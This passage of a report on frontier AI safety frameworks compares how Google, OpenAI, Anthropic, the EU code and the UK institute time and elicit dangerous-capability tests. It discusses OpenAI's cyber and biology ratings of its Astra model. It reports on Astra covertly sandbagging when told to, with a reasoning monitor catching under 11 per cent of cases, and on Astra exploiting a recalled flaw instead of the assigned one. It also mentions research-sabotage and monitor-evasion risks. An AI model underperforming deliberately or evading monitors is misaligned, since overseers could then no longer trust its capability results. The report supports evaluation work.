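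Risk Reports cover internal models only if these pose much greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier models did. This leaves a gap for unfinished models, because one that had advanced only in biology would not have to appear in a report until its public release, and someone could steal its weights before then.

### Google checks again after post-training

Google ties repeat testing to post-training, the stage that supplies most of the skill in a composed capability. After a post-training run, its staff check various checkpoints for material improvement over the last one that was fully assessed. They consider each checkpoint's origin, size, input types and scores on general benchmarks, and may also run lighter versions of the dangerous-capability tests. Google repeats the full assessment only if it finds a material improvement and believes that this could undermine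 its reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

Google's initial check is well timed, but it could miss the gains that matter most. A check based on general-knowledge tests such as MMLU would have shown little change between DeepSeek's R1-Zero and the finished R1, despite R1's gains in programming. Google's method therefore needs general benchmarks that include long practical tasks.

Google can also change its safety margin. If progress is too fast for the existing margin, it may test more often or adjust its alert thresholds. If a model crosses an alert threshold but remains far from the critical level, Google may update the threshold as part of its response. Updating is sensible when the original threshold was badly placed, but outsiders have little way to tell whether it was. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment, considers the new version an improvement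 but concludes that it still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

For automated AI research, Google can use its own rate of progress as evidence instead of elicitation, because it doesn't expect any other group to put significantly more effort into automating this work than it does. Developers have no similar alternative for weapons, because a company that isn't trying to build a weapon has no record of how much its model would help.

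### OpenAI's framework is changing

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for testing a model that almost never refuses, with the best available scaffolds. In August 2026, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds first outlined in 2023.

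OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would move a major decision to just before the stage that turns knowledge into usable skill, so developers would need to forecast the model's capability ceiling after that stage as well as measure its current capabilities. OpenAI says it is working towards full safety cases. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misalignment incidents.

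### What the EU code and the UK protocol add

Of the four texts, the EU code has the most demanding standard for elicitation. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art methods to avoid under-elicitation and sandbagging, and the code lists fine-tuning, scaffolding, tools and extra computation as examples. Their elicitation must at least match what relevant misusers could achieve. The safety margin must allow for gains after the assessment and for weaknesses in the assessment, which are the two main reasons a test of an unfinished model can give too low a score. The code doesn't give a number for the margin, so regulators have to judge whether each company's is large enough.

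The UK AI Security Institute's elicitation protocol gives evaluators practical guidance but doesn't specify when a company must test. It grades testing by intensity, so a company could use its tiers to define words like "appropriate" and "significant". For example, the company could promise top-tier elicitation for any model that one more round of training might push past a threshold.

### How OpenAI rated Astra as Critical

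OpenAI's rating of GPT-6 Astra is the most prominent recent case of a company applying its policy. Under that policy, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

OpenAI had not reached a final rating when it announced on 7 August that it could not rule out this level. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was still evaluating the model and planned to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to test it before release. OpenAI had already paused any work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements.

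On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the first model to meet the threshold. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in a widely used JavaScript engine. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that this score may be inflated. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different published flaw and exploited that one instead. The scoring is also generous, since a model earns full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts gains full control.

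OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also found and exploited two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led tests, it discovered unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

The newly discovered flaws are the best evidence, because Astra could not have memorised them. OpenAI only had to show that Astra's ceiling was above the threshold, not measure it, but OpenAI still had to generalise from a few targets to "many" systems.

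The published cyber results on the recent flaws come from Astra with access through Daybreak Blue, a programme that gives defenders wider use of Astra's cyber abilities. The results are therefore evidence about the adversary ceiling, not about what the default public version offers.

### Below Critical in biology

OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology, and one of the results behind that decision depended on how OpenAI counted refusals. It ran four tests relevant to the High threshold and scored each one twice, the second time counting every refusal as a success.

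| Test | Ordinary score | Refusals counted as successes | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit Knowledge | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

The Tacit Knowledge scores are equivalent to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers out of 60. Astra falls well below the threshold if refusals count as failures, but above it if they are excluded (86 per cent) or counted as successes (90 per cent). OpenAI calls the adjusted score a conservative upper bound, but it allows only for correct answers that Astra may have withheld by refusing. Better tools or training might also correct some of the wrong answers.

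OpenAI had to rely on low scores for the Critical threshold in biology. A model would reach that threshold if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering process without human intervention. OpenAI used four proxy tasks that involved predicting laboratory results, and on three of them it also reported scores for a helpful-only version of the model.

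| Proxy task | Astra | Helpful-only version | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging of a viral vector | 0.528 | — | 0.600 |
| Protein function | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Virus–host interaction | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Co-evolution (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |

The helpful-only version did slightly better on two tasks and worse on one, so testing only one version would have missed the highest score on at least one task. OpenAI took the better result where it had both. The thresholds are less certain than the scores. OpenAI calls them preliminary and says they were difficult to set. For three of the four, it consulted a survey of 14 outside experts.

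Both versions of Astra scored zero on a test, which OpenAI is retiring, of predicting which proteins would bind. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6 per cent. Redwood Research advises evaluators to look for this kind of unexpected drop. OpenAI found that some interim checkpoints had used the name of a setting to work out how many correct answers each question had. But such a leak would tend to raise scores, so it doesn't explain the zeros.

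OpenAI also examined whether Astra could hide deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging. When told to sandbag on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge, Astra lowered its accuracy from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. When the models were also told to avoid detection, a monitor that read their written reasoning caught almost every case of sandbagging by GPT-5.6 Sol but fewer than 11 per cent of cases by Astra. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect covert sandbagging by Astra.

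That experiment weakens the low biology scores as evidence of inability, because the absence of suspicious reasoning is now little evidence that Astra was trying. It doesn't show that Astra held back on the biology tests, since Astra was following instructions in the experiment. Fine-tuning on correct demonstrations, which worked for Taylor and colleagues, would be a better check. In the system card, OpenAI lists scaffolding and prompting among the methods it tried, describes the results as a lower bound, and names additional fine-tuning as one way to bring out more capability.

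### Fine-tuning and snapshots in practice

Steven Adler, who previously worked on dangerous-capability evaluations at OpenAI, found in 2025 that task-specific fine-tuning was not the norm among leading developers. OpenAI's gpt-oss study later that year was an important exception, but it concerned a model whose weights the company was about to publish. Fine-tuning is also relevant to a model with private weights if someone steals them, or if the company's next round of training is likely to teach the same skills. The company may still think it is less relevant because users can't fine-tune the model themselves.

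Testing several snapshots is more common. Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 4 models describe tests on versions from different points in training, including helpful-only versions. This reduces the risk that arose with o1's near-final checkpoint, but it doesn't account for future training.

In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It wrote a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work rather than rely on those assessments alone.

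METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report and agreed with its conclusion on automated research, but found the evidence in the report inadequate. An outside expert who already knows a lot about current models can believe a conclusion that the report doesn't establish, but a reader without that knowledge would have to take it on trust.

Anthropic has also revised its definition of the threshold twice, in April and July 2026, and says that it has proved difficult to put into practice. Under the current version, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation also meets the threshold. Like Google's use of its own research record, this second condition doesn't require eliciting the ability in a test. But it can give only a late warning,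 because the effect has to be visible or expected before it counts.

In December 2025, SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. SaferAI estimated that a company could reach 52 per cent by adopting the best practices found in the other frameworks. These scores measure written commitments, so a company could score badly and still test its models well, or the reverse. They also predate the current versions of Anthropic's and Google's policies.

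### What access do outside evaluators get?

The tests of Astra show how much an outside evaluator's results depend on access. SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit that also tested gpt-oss, received a pre-release checkpoint, a helpful-only version and two versions with safeguards. It ran its capability tests with OpenAI's safety classifiers switched off. In one set of six tasks, an agent had to reproduce biological AI models from published papers. The helpful-only version of Astra reached 83 per cent of the published performance, compared with 69 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra did no better than GPT-5.6 Sol on one of SecureBio's question-based tests and worse on another. An evaluator that had only those two tests would have missed Astra's gain on the reproduction tasks.

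SecureBio also leaves refusals out of the score, while OpenAI counts them as successes. SecureBio's method would lower the adjusted score on OpenAI's virology results from 63 to about 60 per cent. This small difference would grow with the refusal rate, so outside and internal scores are comparable only if both parties report how many questions the model refused.

The UK AI Security Institute had less opportunity to test what Astra could do in practice. It measured whether the model could control its written reasoning and how much it could work out without writing its reasoning down. According to OpenAI, the institute could not complete its agentic tests of how easily others can monitor Astra, and limited time reduced the depth of its analysis. On long simulated cyber tasks, up to 80 per cent of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing. The institute therefore made no claim about whether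 Astra could evade monitoring in practice. Composed capabilities show up mostly in long agentic tasks, which take the most time to test, so a short testing period tends to leave out the most informative results.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) separates access to the model, information about it and time to test it. It proposes three levels, from sending prompts with minimal information to full access to the model's internals with comprehensive information. Too little access, information or time can limit the estimate. For example, an evaluator who has the weights but doesn't know the tool format used in training may repeat METR's problem with o1. An evaluator who can only send prompts can't fine-tune the model, even if they know the format.

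The EU code partly meets this need. Once a model is on the market, signatories must give suitable independent evaluators free access to its most capable version and to the corresponding version with the fewest safety measures, such as a helpful-only model. The evaluators can then correct a mistaken estimate, but only after release.

Anthropic's outside review process mainly gives reviewers access to the company's reasoning. Anthropic shares its Risk Report with them, withholding only what it must for legal reasons, and asks for public comments within 30 days. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company, and they may criticise it as long as they protect confidential information. The review is mandatory only when a report covers a model over the automated-research threshold and has significant redactions, or when the trust that helps oversee Anthropic asks for one. Reviewers can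 find gaps in the argument this way, as METR did, but they need access to the model to test whether stronger elicitation would raise the score.
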